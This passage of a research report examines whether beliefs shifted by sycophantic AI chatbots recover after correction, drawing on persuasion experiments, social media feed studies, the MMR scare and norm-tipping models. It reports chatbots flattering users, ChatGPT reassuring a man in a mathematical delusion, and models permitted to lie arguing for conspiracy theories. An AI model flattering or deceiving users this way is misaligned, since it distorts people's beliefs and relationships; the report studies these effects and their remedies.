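| Hackenburg and colleagues | Asked for a donation | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
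| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy position | 5 to 10 months | 14% of the effect |

The political results don't fit a constant rate of fading. If people kept 39% of the effect each month, 15% would be left after two months and less than 1% after five, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% in measurements taken mostly after about ten months. The effect may fade quickly at first and then much more slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues. The remaining 1.9 points may still be fading slowly or may be permanent, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

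Even if most of the effect of persuasion is gone within a year, the effect of flattery may last longer. An AI that argues for a position chosen by researchers often moves people away from what they thought before. Once it stops, their old reasons, their friends and the newspapers they read can all move them back. A flattering chatbot moves people further in the direction they already lean, and those same influences may keep them there. If a chatbot has encouraged someone who was already inclined to blame their sister for a quarrel, it isn't obvious what would bring them back to their earlier level of doubt.

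Another possibility is that shifts caused by flattery are shallow. People have little reason to examine a reply that agrees with them, and attitudes that change without much thought tend to change back sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections. That could have made the AI's effect fade faster than the human persuaders', but at least as large a share of it lasted.

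The conspiracy experiments also address the worry that people who have become very sure of something can no longer be persuaded. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the conversations worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. The AI reduced their confidence more than either a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The strongest believers changed most, though they also had the most room to change. Strong conviction alone therefore doesn't show that a belief is locked in, at least among people willing to complete the conversation.

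These effects might outlast the political ones because the AI was arguing for a conclusion that most other sources also support, so people would keep seeing evidence for it afterwards. On a disputed policy, they would keep hearing both sides. If this explanation is right, the effects of flattery would last longer the more the people and sources around someone agree with the chatbot.

### Errors people repeat on their own

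People can also learn a way of judging things from an AI and keep applying it without the AI's help. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical task. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors. When these people later did the task alone, they made the same errors.

This happened even though the task was easy to do without help and the AI's mistakes were noticeable. Removing the AI did not restore the judgments people would have made without it, at least in the next phase of the experiment. But nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so they had little reason to change their approach. A doctor, by contrast, would sometimes learn over months of real work that a diagnosis was mistaken.

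Flattery could leave similar habits behind. Someone who has spent a year hearing from a chatbot that their colleagues are unreasonable may assume the same of a new colleague they have never discussed with it. Ordinary feedback corrects such mistakes much less well than it does in medicine, because no test result can show that a colleague meant well.

### People an AI misled and then corrected

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to exposure followed by correction. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that was allowed to lie then argued for or against it. Those who had heard the case for the theory rated their belief again, then learned that the AI had misled them and had a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims one by one.

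In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, average belief in the theory started at 55 out of 100. The model's arguments for the theory raised it by 13.6 points, and the correction then lowered it by 19.2, to about 6 points below where it started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. In one illustrative case, a participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%.

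The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, but earlier studies of the same kind found almost no change in such groups. So the correction left people more doubtful than if they had never been exposed. That is good when the theory is false, but if a chatbot had merely exaggerated a reasonable opinion, a correction that went too far would leave people too doubtful of it.

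People whom the AI first misled and then corrected ended with a smaller drop in belief than people who heard only the case against the theory. Those who were corrected finished 6 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 3 in the second, compared with about 12 and 13 for those who heard only the case against. Some of the original persuasion may have survived the correction. But the correction answered specific false claims, while the other conversation made the whole case against the theory, and this difference alone might explain the gap.

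The correction also came minutes after the false claims, so people had no time to start using the new belief to explain other things. These participants had started out unsure, and few of them had probably told their friends that they were now convinced. The correction also gave people much more than a rollback would, because the second AI went through what the first had said. Costello and colleagues show that people can be talked out of a belief an AI has just talked them into, but not whether they would gradually lose the belief without being corrected, or whether the correction would last for months.

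When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for the theories still raised belief by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Rebutting falsehoods would do little to counter such arguments, or the one-sided facts a sycophantic chatbot presents.

In a fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but none produced a statistically clear rise in the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory. This is encouraging for the population as a whole, because if people mostly keep a new belief to themselves, they reinforce it less in one another and the shift is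 less likely to outlast its cause. But opinions that flattery strengthens may spread more easily, since telling a friend that one's boss is incompetent risks less embarrassment than telling them about chemtrails.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, is one of the best-known cases of recovery outside the laboratory. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his story in *The New York Times* in August 2025. Over three weeks that May, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new and powerful kind of mathematics. He asked it many times whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He stopped believing the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

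This happened after OpenAI had rolled back its April update, so the rollback did not protect him. He gave up the belief because of a second opinion from a system that had taken no part in the conversation. That fits the theoretical result that evidence from outside the loop is the most direct remedy. But we can't tell from a single case how often people recover, and news stories about recovery leave out people who never come to doubt their discoveries.

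### A model that disagrees

Gemini helped Brooks by disagreeing with him. But a company probably couldn't correct users' beliefs in general by making its chatbot argue more, because agreement and disagreement don't have equal and opposite effects on confidence.

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed a medical complaint with the help of an AI that spoke its advice aloud. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points on the study's scale when the AI agreed with their diagnosis, but fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 482 US adults became more confident when an AI agreed with them but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. Participants also thought less of the AI that disagreed.

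The small average fall in confidence after the AI disagreed combines two different reactions. Some people in the diagnosis study kept their own answer and became moderately less sure of it. Others switched to the AI's answer and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own, so their change of belief barely affected the average. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that it takes about eleven disagreements to undo one agreement.

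This suggests that having the AI disagree may not restore people's earlier beliefs. Suppose a chatbot has raised someone's confidence in a business plan from 50 to 60 out of 100, and a corrected version now criticizes the plan. They might dismiss the criticism and stay near 60, or accept it and become 60% sure that the plan will fail. In neither case do they return to 50. However, people in both studies were reacting to the AI's first response to their view, with no flattery beforehand, so neither study tests whether disagreement reverses the effects of flattery. Someone used to constant agreement might find a sudden objection either more striking or easier to ignore.

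### Warnings and notices

Several experiments have tested whether people discount an AI's influence once they know about its bias. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts from their lives with an AI. Some saw a label warning that the chatbot "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong". The label made them trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. It did not reliably change how much the chatbot's flattery made them feel they were right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

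In the model by Chandra and colleagues, warned users trust a sycophantic chatbot less and also discount what it says. The participants who saw the label seem to have trusted the chatbot less without discounting what it said.

Warnings also failed in two experiments on writing with AI. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote about a public issue while an AI offered to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes moved towards it. Most noticed neither the slant nor the change in their views. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped", whether they warned people before the task or told them about the bias afterwards.

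The explanation people received afterwards is the closest match to a notice for past users. They had written part of the argument themselves, which may make it feel like their own. The same could be true of someone who spent an evening working out a grievance with a chatbot.

A general warning also leaves people to decide which of the AI's claims to doubt, and they are poor at this. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

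*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), which builds on the work of Vicente and Matute, reports that a warning did reduce the bias people took on. This warning may have worked where others failed because the rules of the original image task were clear enough for people to check the AI's answer themselves. Someone who learns that a chatbot flatters people can't check in the same way whether they were right to leave a party early. For beliefs of that kind, a notice would probably have to address what the chatbot told the user, as the second conversation did in the conspiracy experiments.

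### The missing experiment

Researchers could test recovery directly by exposing people to a flattering chatbot, correcting the chatbot, and following those people for months alongside others who were never flattered. Parts of this design already exist. In their three-week experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues checked the chatbots' replies to confirm that the flattering and neutral versions behaved differently. *AI Sycophancy* (LaMontagne, 2026) describes a project under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that separately varies "verbal" sycophancy, such as praise and reassurance, and "numerical" sycophancy, in which the AI moves its factual answer closer to the user's belief. The project will measure how far opinions shift and how good people's decisions are. Adding a correction and a long follow-up to such a design would test whether those shifts reverse.

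Researchers would randomly assign people to groups such as these:

| Group | First two months | Next twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Impartial chatbot | Impartial chatbot |
| No chatbot | None | None |
| Corrected | Flattering chatbot | Impartial chatbot |
| Corrected and notified | Flattering chatbot | Notice, then impartial chatbot |
| Withdrawn | Flattering chatbot | None |

Researchers would mainly compare the corrected group with the never-exposed group on the same day. The withdrawn group would show whether talking to a corrected model speeds recovery beyond what time alone does. Everyone would have to return regularly to one belief, such as who was at fault in a particular dispute. Researchers would record the belief and the person's confidence in it at the end of the first two months, then perhaps after one, three, six and twelve more months.

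The small size of any lasting effect would make it hard to detect. If 39% of the 2.68-point effect that Rathje and colleagues found after one flattering conversation remained a month later, the gap would be about 1 point. Assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's starting scores, an experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If only 14% remained, it would need about 25,000 in each group. A smaller experiment could easily find no difference, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that beliefs had fully recovered. Two months of flattery might produce a larger shift that is easier to track, but nobody knows how much larger.

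Assigning individuals would also miss how people influence one another. To test for hysteresis in a population, researchers would have to assign whole communities, such as student residences or workplaces, so that people flattered by their chatbot could keep reassuring each other after the correction. The study would need many communities, because people in the same one would not be independent cases.

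This design conflicts with the ethical norm that researchers who mislead people tell them so as soon as possible, as Costello and colleagues did, because telling the corrected group would turn it into the notified group. Researchers could limit the harm by choosing low-stakes disputes and stopping early for anyone who became distressed. An AI company could avoid deliberately adding flattery by releasing its next, less sycophantic model to a random half of its users a few months before the rest and surveying both halves. Without a never-exposed group, this couldn't show whether recovery was complete, but it would show whether correcting the model changes existing users' beliefs.

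## What happened when other misleading influences on the public were removed?

No one has run such an experiment with a chatbot, but researchers have run a similar one with a social media feed. X (formerly Twitter) lets users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The algorithmic feed hides or reorders some of those posts and adds others from accounts they don't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

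Before the experiment, about three-quarters of these people used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and posts from news organisations 58% less common. The table shows each group's results at the end of the experiment.

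| Measure (%) | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

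Switching the algorithm on changed people's views, but switching it off had no detectable effect. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, people who gained the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who lost it moved 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, switching the algorithm off could have moved views back by at most about 0.03, a quarter of the effect of switching it on.

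### What the algorithm left behind

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasted because it had affected which accounts people followed. People who were switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Long-term users who were switched off the algorithm didn't detectably change the kinds of account they followed, so they kept seeing posts from people it had probably introduced them to.

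This is hysteresis in one sense, because the setting returned to its old level and people's views did not. But the setting was only part of the cause. People may have kept their views because they kept hearing the same arguments from the accounts they followed, in which case the views would fade if they also unfollowed those accounts. A chatbot could have a similar lasting effect. Someone who has heard from a chatbot for months that their family treats them badly may have joined a forum for people who have cut off their relatives, and they will probably still be reading it after the company corrects the chatbot.

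The experiment didn't follow anyone through gaining the algorithm and then losing it. The people who lost it were long-term users, while those who gained it had earlier chosen to do without it. The second group was slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but people who care enough about control to turn an algorithm off may also react differently to what it shows them. Neither gaining nor losing the algorithm detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

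Seven weeks is also a short time to look for recovery. Suppose that long-term users had shifted by the same 0.12, and that the shift halved every two months once they lost the algorithm. It would have fallen by about 0.05 by the end of the experiment, a larger drop than is consistent with the data. If it halved every year, it would have fallen by only 0.01, too little for the researchers to detect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociology researcher Celia Díaz Catalán similarly says that nobody knows whether the effect persists, grows or weakens in the long run.

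### The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram

The X results offer a new explanation for an earlier null result. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

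An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would find no change whether the algorithm had never influenced anyone or had a lasting influence. Gauthier and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities because they also switched the algorithm on. They suggest that Facebook and Instagram users, like those of X, had already followed the accounts that influenced them.

But the null result has other possible explanations. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Guess and colleagues thought three months might have been too short. They also noted that participants' friends were still using the algorithm, which could have affected the posts participants saw.

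The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithm did, so the experiment didn't simply remove a misleading influence. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. The comparison group therefore saw less untrustworthy news than the algorithm normally showed, and the experiment can't show what removing the normal version would have done.

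Leaving a platform seems to have more effect than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less polarized. They suggest this is because deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

The effects of other influences have faded within weeks. In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours a week of Fox News, a conservative US television channel. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) explains that Broockman and Kalla offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Over four weeks that September, the paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They had to pass quizzes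 on what they had seen, and Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that the viewers answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

The month of watching CNN changed some of these viewers' beliefs. News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (2022) reports that it raised the share who accepted that COVID-19 can cause long-term illness by 5 percentage points. It lowered the share who thought Joe Biden's supporters were pleased about the shooting of a police officer by 10 points. The viewers' rating of Trump fell by about 3 points. But their views on race, climate change and policing stayed largely the same, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

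These beliefs changed even though most of the viewers had watched Fox for years and were committed Republicans who disliked CNN. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to "partisan coverage filtering," in which each channel leaves out facts that would embarrass its own side. During the study, for example, CNN devoted about 10,000 words to the severity of COVID-19, and Fox about 700. Sycophantic chatbots also seem to change beliefs mainly by presenting one-sided facts. If so, a corrected chatbot that supplied the missing facts might change some beliefs within weeks, as long as users still raised the subject.

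Two months after the payments stopped, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and the changes had largely disappeared. This doesn't show how quickly CNN's effect would have faded by itself, because Fox had replaced it. Some fading was likely even without Fox. *Dynamic Persuasion*, which reports three experiments on partisan media, found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week, well short of two months.

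Views persisted in the X experiment, where users kept the accounts they had followed, and faded in the Fox experiment, where viewers returned to their old channel. In both cases, people's views matched what they went on reading or watching. What a past user of a flattering chatbot believes a year later may likewise depend on whom they talk to and what they read in that year. On the Fox result, Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla's caution that people willing to be paid to watch another channel may not be typical of that channel's opponents.

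### A vaccine scare that scientists refuted

Neither experiment included a public refutation, but Britain's scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine did. In February 1998, the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in the medical journal *The Lancet*, suggesting that the vaccine might be linked to autism and bowel disease. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a study of whom parents believed, notes that few scientists supported the idea and that the government quickly reassured parents. Vaccine uptake still fell, to as little as 58% in some areas, and the story stayed in the news for years.

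The table shows how many children in England had received the vaccine by their second birthday. The figures up to 1998 are from a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament. The later ones are from NHS Digital's *NHS Immunisation Statistics*, The Independent's *More children having MMR vaccine*, *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013) and the UK Health Security Agency's annual report, *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026).

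| Year ending in March | Vaccinated by age two | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 91.9% | |
| 1998 | 90.8% | *The Lancet* publishes the study |
| 2004 | 79.9% | Lowest point |
| 2005 | 81% | First rise since 1996 |
| 2009 | 84.9% | |
| 2010 | 88.2% | *The Lancet* retracts the study |
| 2013 | 92.3% | Highest since the vaccine's introduction in 1988 |
| 2026 | 87.9% | |

Uptake fell by 12 points and took nine years to recover from its lowest point. It might have risen above 92% without the scare, so nobody can be sure the recovery was complete, but little of the original drop seems to have remained by 2013.

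The retraction can't explain most of this recovery. *The Lancet* withdrew the study in February 2010, and by the 2010 figure, uptake had already risen two-thirds of the way from its lowest point to its 2013 peak. That figure counts children who turned two by the end of March, most of whom had been due their first dose about a year earlier.

Earlier refutations may have helped, but not quickly. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, yet uptake kept falling for five years or more after the original publication. It began to rise around 2004, when ten of Wakefield's co-authors publicly withdrew the study's interpretation. News coverage may have mattered more than the science. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* describes a three-month newspaper campaign against the vaccine in South Wales, after which uptake fell further in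 the newspaper's area than in the surrounding region. The national recovery could therefore be due as much to reduced news coverage as to parents accepting the evidence, and the yearly figures can't separate the two effects.

The uptake figures also don't show that anyone changed their mind. Each year's figure describes a new group of two-year-olds, and most parents deciding in 2012 were not the ones who had refused in 2002. Uptake could have recovered completely even if every parent who once feared the vaccine still feared it. Some children remained unprotected long after the scare. The same review links a steep rise in measles in 2013 to adolescents who had missed the vaccine between 1998 and 2003. Their parents had had at least ten years to reconsider, and the UK had run a catch-up campaign in 2008–09 (the subject of a survey in *Attitudinal and Demographic Predictors of Measles-Mumps-Rubella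 Vaccine (MMR) Uptake*, Brown, Fraser and colleagues, 2011). Some of those parents may have stopped believing the claim but never arranged the missing dose.

The recent fall to 87.9% looks like part of a wider decline in vaccination rather than a return of the old scare. UKHSA's *Parents urged to vaccinate children at the right time to protect them* (2026) describes a decade of slow decline in uptake of all childhood vaccines in England. Since 2017, uptake of MMR at age two has fallen by 3.7 points, and uptake at age one of the 6-in-1 vaccine, which protects babies against diseases such as polio and tetanus, has fallen by 2.9 points.

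### Influences that lasted for years

Parents who saw the MMR scare in the news also saw doctors and officials contradict it, but almost nobody was free to contradict the antisemitism that German children were taught under Nazism at school, in the Hitler Youth and on the radio. After 1945, the Allies abolished the institutions that had taught it, and both new German states publicly condemned Nazism. Together, they removed and refuted the influence more thoroughly than any AI company is likely to manage with sycophancy.

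Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, examined whether the effects of Nazi indoctrination persisted half a century later. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 with questions such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to give extreme answers to many of these questions. People born earlier were less antisemitic than those born in the 1930s, so old age alone doesn't explain the difference.

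No comparable survey from 1945 exists, so nobody can say what fraction of the original shift remained. Many people in that generation may have changed their minds, and most did not give extreme answers. But enough kept these beliefs for the difference to be visible 50 to 60 years later. Since Germans born after the war were less antisemitic, average antisemitism in the population would have fallen as they replaced their elders, even if no elders changed their minds.

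The indoctrination had left the strongest mark in districts where antisemitic parties had already done well before 1914. This is a reason to worry about sycophancy, because a flattering chatbot also builds on what people are already inclined to think. In most other respects the two cases are very different. A chatbot doesn't control what its users hear from everyone else, and it doesn't push them all towards the same hatred.

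East Germany is a better measure of how quickly beliefs recover. The state there promised its citizens work and security for four decades, until reunification with the West in 1990. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002, using repeated interviews with the same households. Respondents said whether the state or individuals should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill or old. East Germans favoured the state more, even after the researchers allowed for their lower incomes. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

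The gap narrowed between the two surveys. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at that pace it would disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. Roughly two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their views, and the other third came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

This influence ended without an ordinary refutation, since no fact can show a preference for a generous welfare state to be false. The case is therefore closer than a vaccine scare to many of the judgments that chatbots endorse, such as whether a person owes their sister an apology. But East Germans also had new reasons to want a strong state, because many lost their jobs after reunification, and adjusting for income may not capture how insecure they felt. Some of the gap in 1997 may have been a response to the 1990s rather than a remnant of communism.

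### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average can recover as new adults replace older ones, even if no individual recovers. Suppose that adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, and that flattery has permanently raised every adult's confidence by 10 points. If the company then corrected its chatbots and everyone who turned 18 afterwards was unaffected, the average would still be 5 points too high after 30 years and would take 60 years to return to the baseline. Similarly, if replacement accounted for only a third of the narrowing in the East German figures, replacement alone would have taken three times as long at the same pace, or 60 to 120 years.

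When beliefs recover because new people replace those who were misled, they recover faster in groups with quick turnover, such as a company's new recruits or a university's students. Parents of two-year-olds are another such group, which may be why vaccine uptake recovered within a decade. Among voters as a whole, replacement would take most of a lifetime, and longer if new voters picked up the mistaken belief from their elders. However, people have sometimes given up even an entrenched practice, such as footbinding in China, much faster than one generation replaces another.

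Researchers can tell the two routes apart only by questioning the same people more than once, as the German household survey did. An annual poll of new people each time would show the same falling average in both cases. The difference is large for the people concerned. If a chatbot persuaded someone in 2025 to stop speaking to their sister, a better chatbot for people who come of age in 2040 will not help either sibling.

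Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, while the Nazi regime lasted 12 years and East Germany about 40. This shorter exposure gives some grounds for optimism. If a chatbot's effect also grows with time, as the difference between older and younger East Germans suggests for communism, fixing sycophancy soon would leave less to undo. Age at exposure could also matter. Germans who were exposed to Nazi propaganda as adults were less antisemitic decades later than those exposed as children, so teenagers who use flattering chatbots may recover more slowly than adults who do.

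## Why do people keep up a shared view that many no longer hold?

Household surveys like the German one record what people say in private. In public, people may keep voicing a view they no longer believe because they expect trouble if they contradict everyone else. Private opinion could therefore recover from a belief shift while the views people voice in public remain shifted. Theories of social norms explain when this can happen.

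### What makes something a norm

A social norm, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it, is a behaviour people prefer to follow because they expect others to follow it and to think people should. Her *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) sorts shared behaviours by whether people's preferences depend on what they expect of others. People use umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do, so their preference is unconditional. A parent's preference is conditional if they hit a disobedient child only because other parents do so and would look down on a parent who didn't.

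A convention depends only on what people expect others to do, while a social norm also depends on what they expect others to approve of. The examples in the table concern an office that uses a chatbot to assess proposals.

| | Why people keep it up | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief | They think it is true | A manager thinks the chatbot is a good judge of proposals | Evidence that it isn't |
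| Habit | It suits them, whatever others do | The manager asks it about every proposal | Something more convenient |
| Convention | Others do it, and it is useful to match them | Everyone saves the assessments in the same format | Expecting others to switch |
| Social norm | Others do it and think everyone should | Staff attach the chatbot's approval so as not to seem careless | Expecting others to switch and not to disapprove |

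Changing people's beliefs may not be enough to change a norm. Bicchieri describes campaigns that told new mothers about the benefits of starting to breastfeed immediately after birth. She thinks the campaigns failed because even a mother who believed the advice could expect her mother-in-law's anger and other women's scorn if she followed it.

### Hiding a change of mind

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. In the model that Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, sets out, a person with private preference *x* chooses a public preference *y* to maximise

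*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*).

*R* is the benefit to the person's reputation, which grows as more people publicly take the same side. *N* is the value of integrity, which is highest when the public preference matches the private one. People whose private views are furthest from what they say in public lose the most integrity by pretending, so they stop first. Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1978–79 surprised even their leaders.

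If enough people hide their views, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. Each person conforms to avoid embarrassment but assumes that the others are sincere, because they can't see why the others conform. They conclude that they are alone and keep quiet, which gives the others one more reason to believe that the view is widely held.

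A gap between what people do and what they approve of doesn't prove that they misjudge one another. Bicchieri cites 2006 surveys from Burkina Faso, in which 72.5% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone genital cutting but only 11.1% supported it. The women may have wrongly thought that others approved, or they may have known that others disapproved and still felt forced to comply. The surveys covered the women's own attitudes but not what they expected of others, so they couldn't distinguish these possibilities. In addition, many of the women were cut as children, when support may have been higher.

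### How a view can survive without believers

Suppose a company moves 100 people into an open-plan office, and all of them publicly call it a success. Each person gains 1 from saying what they think, and loses 3 times the share of colleagues who say the opposite of what that person says. If a share *q* of colleagues already criticise the office, someone who has privately decided it is a failure gets 1 − 3(1 − *q*) from criticising it and −3*q* from praising it.

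| Colleagues who already criticise the office | Value of criticising it | Value of praising it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| One third | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| All | +1 | −3 |

Criticism is the better choice only once more than a third of colleagues criticise the office. If nobody does, each colleague does best by praising it, even if they all privately think it a failure. They would all gain by speaking out together, but whoever went first would lose. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* similarly notes that moving early often puts people at a disadvantage, even when they share reasons to change.

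The calculation depends on what colleagues say, not what they think. The praise could therefore continue even if everybody knew it was insincere, as long as they all expected it to continue. Pluralistic ignorance makes this more likely, because people who think they are alone have no reason to expect anyone to join them.

People who still like the office would join the critics only if more than two-thirds of their colleagues already had. So if 40 of the 100 change their minds, there are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody criticises the office and one in which 40 people do. Someone counting public complaints could get either number from the same private opinions.

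### What lowers the threshold

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, give a general formula for the share of others who must abandon a norm before a person will do so too:

*f* = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*.

Here *b* is the benefit of choosing what one prefers, *p* is the largest possible penalty for differing from others, and γ is how many rounds sooner a person thinks the change would come if they dissented. With *b* = 1, *p* = 3 and γ = 0, the threshold is one third, as in the office.

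Doubling the benefit or halving the penalty would lower the threshold to one sixth, as would expecting to bring the change forward by one round. Someone who expected to bring it forward by two rounds would have a threshold of zero and would speak first. Kuran's model leaves out the motive of hastening the change because it assumes that people think their own influence on the outcome is negligible.

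It also matters whose opinions people care about, a group Bicchieri calls their reference network. An employee who worries only about five close colleagues would need just two of them to speak out, even if the rest of the office kept praising it.

### How one person can stop a change

In the office, everyone who has changed their mind has the same threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example in which thresholds differ among 100 people in a square. One person will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to someone who will join only when the other 99 have. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

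If the person who needed to see one rioter before joining is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but one produces a riot of 100 people and the other a riot of one. If the person replaced were instead the one who needed to see 60 rioters, the riot would stop at 60. A small public protest is therefore weak evidence that few people privately agree with it.

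This fragility depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) modeled people who sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it is. In one version, a person who needs to see two rioters has about a 45% chance of joining a single rioter at each step, so the gap in Granovetter's crowd is no longer much of an obstacle. A little randomness made outcomes in their model more predictable and could sometimes start a cascade in a group with nobody willing to go first.

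Randomness would help much less in the office, where everyone who has changed their mind needs more than a third of colleagues to speak first. By the same formula, if nobody else was criticising the office, each of them would have about a 1 in 800 chance of doing so at any step. Anyone who did would probably go back to praising it before enough others joined in.

### Is there a universal tipping point?

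Experiments suggest that a determined minority can change what everyone else does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in 10 online groups. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a committed minority who always used a different one.

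When this minority made up less than 25% of a group, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. When it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted the name. In one case, one extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% tipping point to apply everywhere. Their model predicts a higher one when people take more of their past interactions into account. With a memory of 12 interactions, which is close to what participants seemed to use, the model predicts a tipping point of about 24%. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), simulations with a memory of 25 interactions put it at around 31%. If real groups behave similarly, it would take a larger minority to overturn a view that people have heard from one another for years.

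Other estimates vary even more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports figures from 3.5% to 40%, although these come from research on very different kinds of change. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as typical for conventions but notes that the figure depends on how people think and how they are connected.

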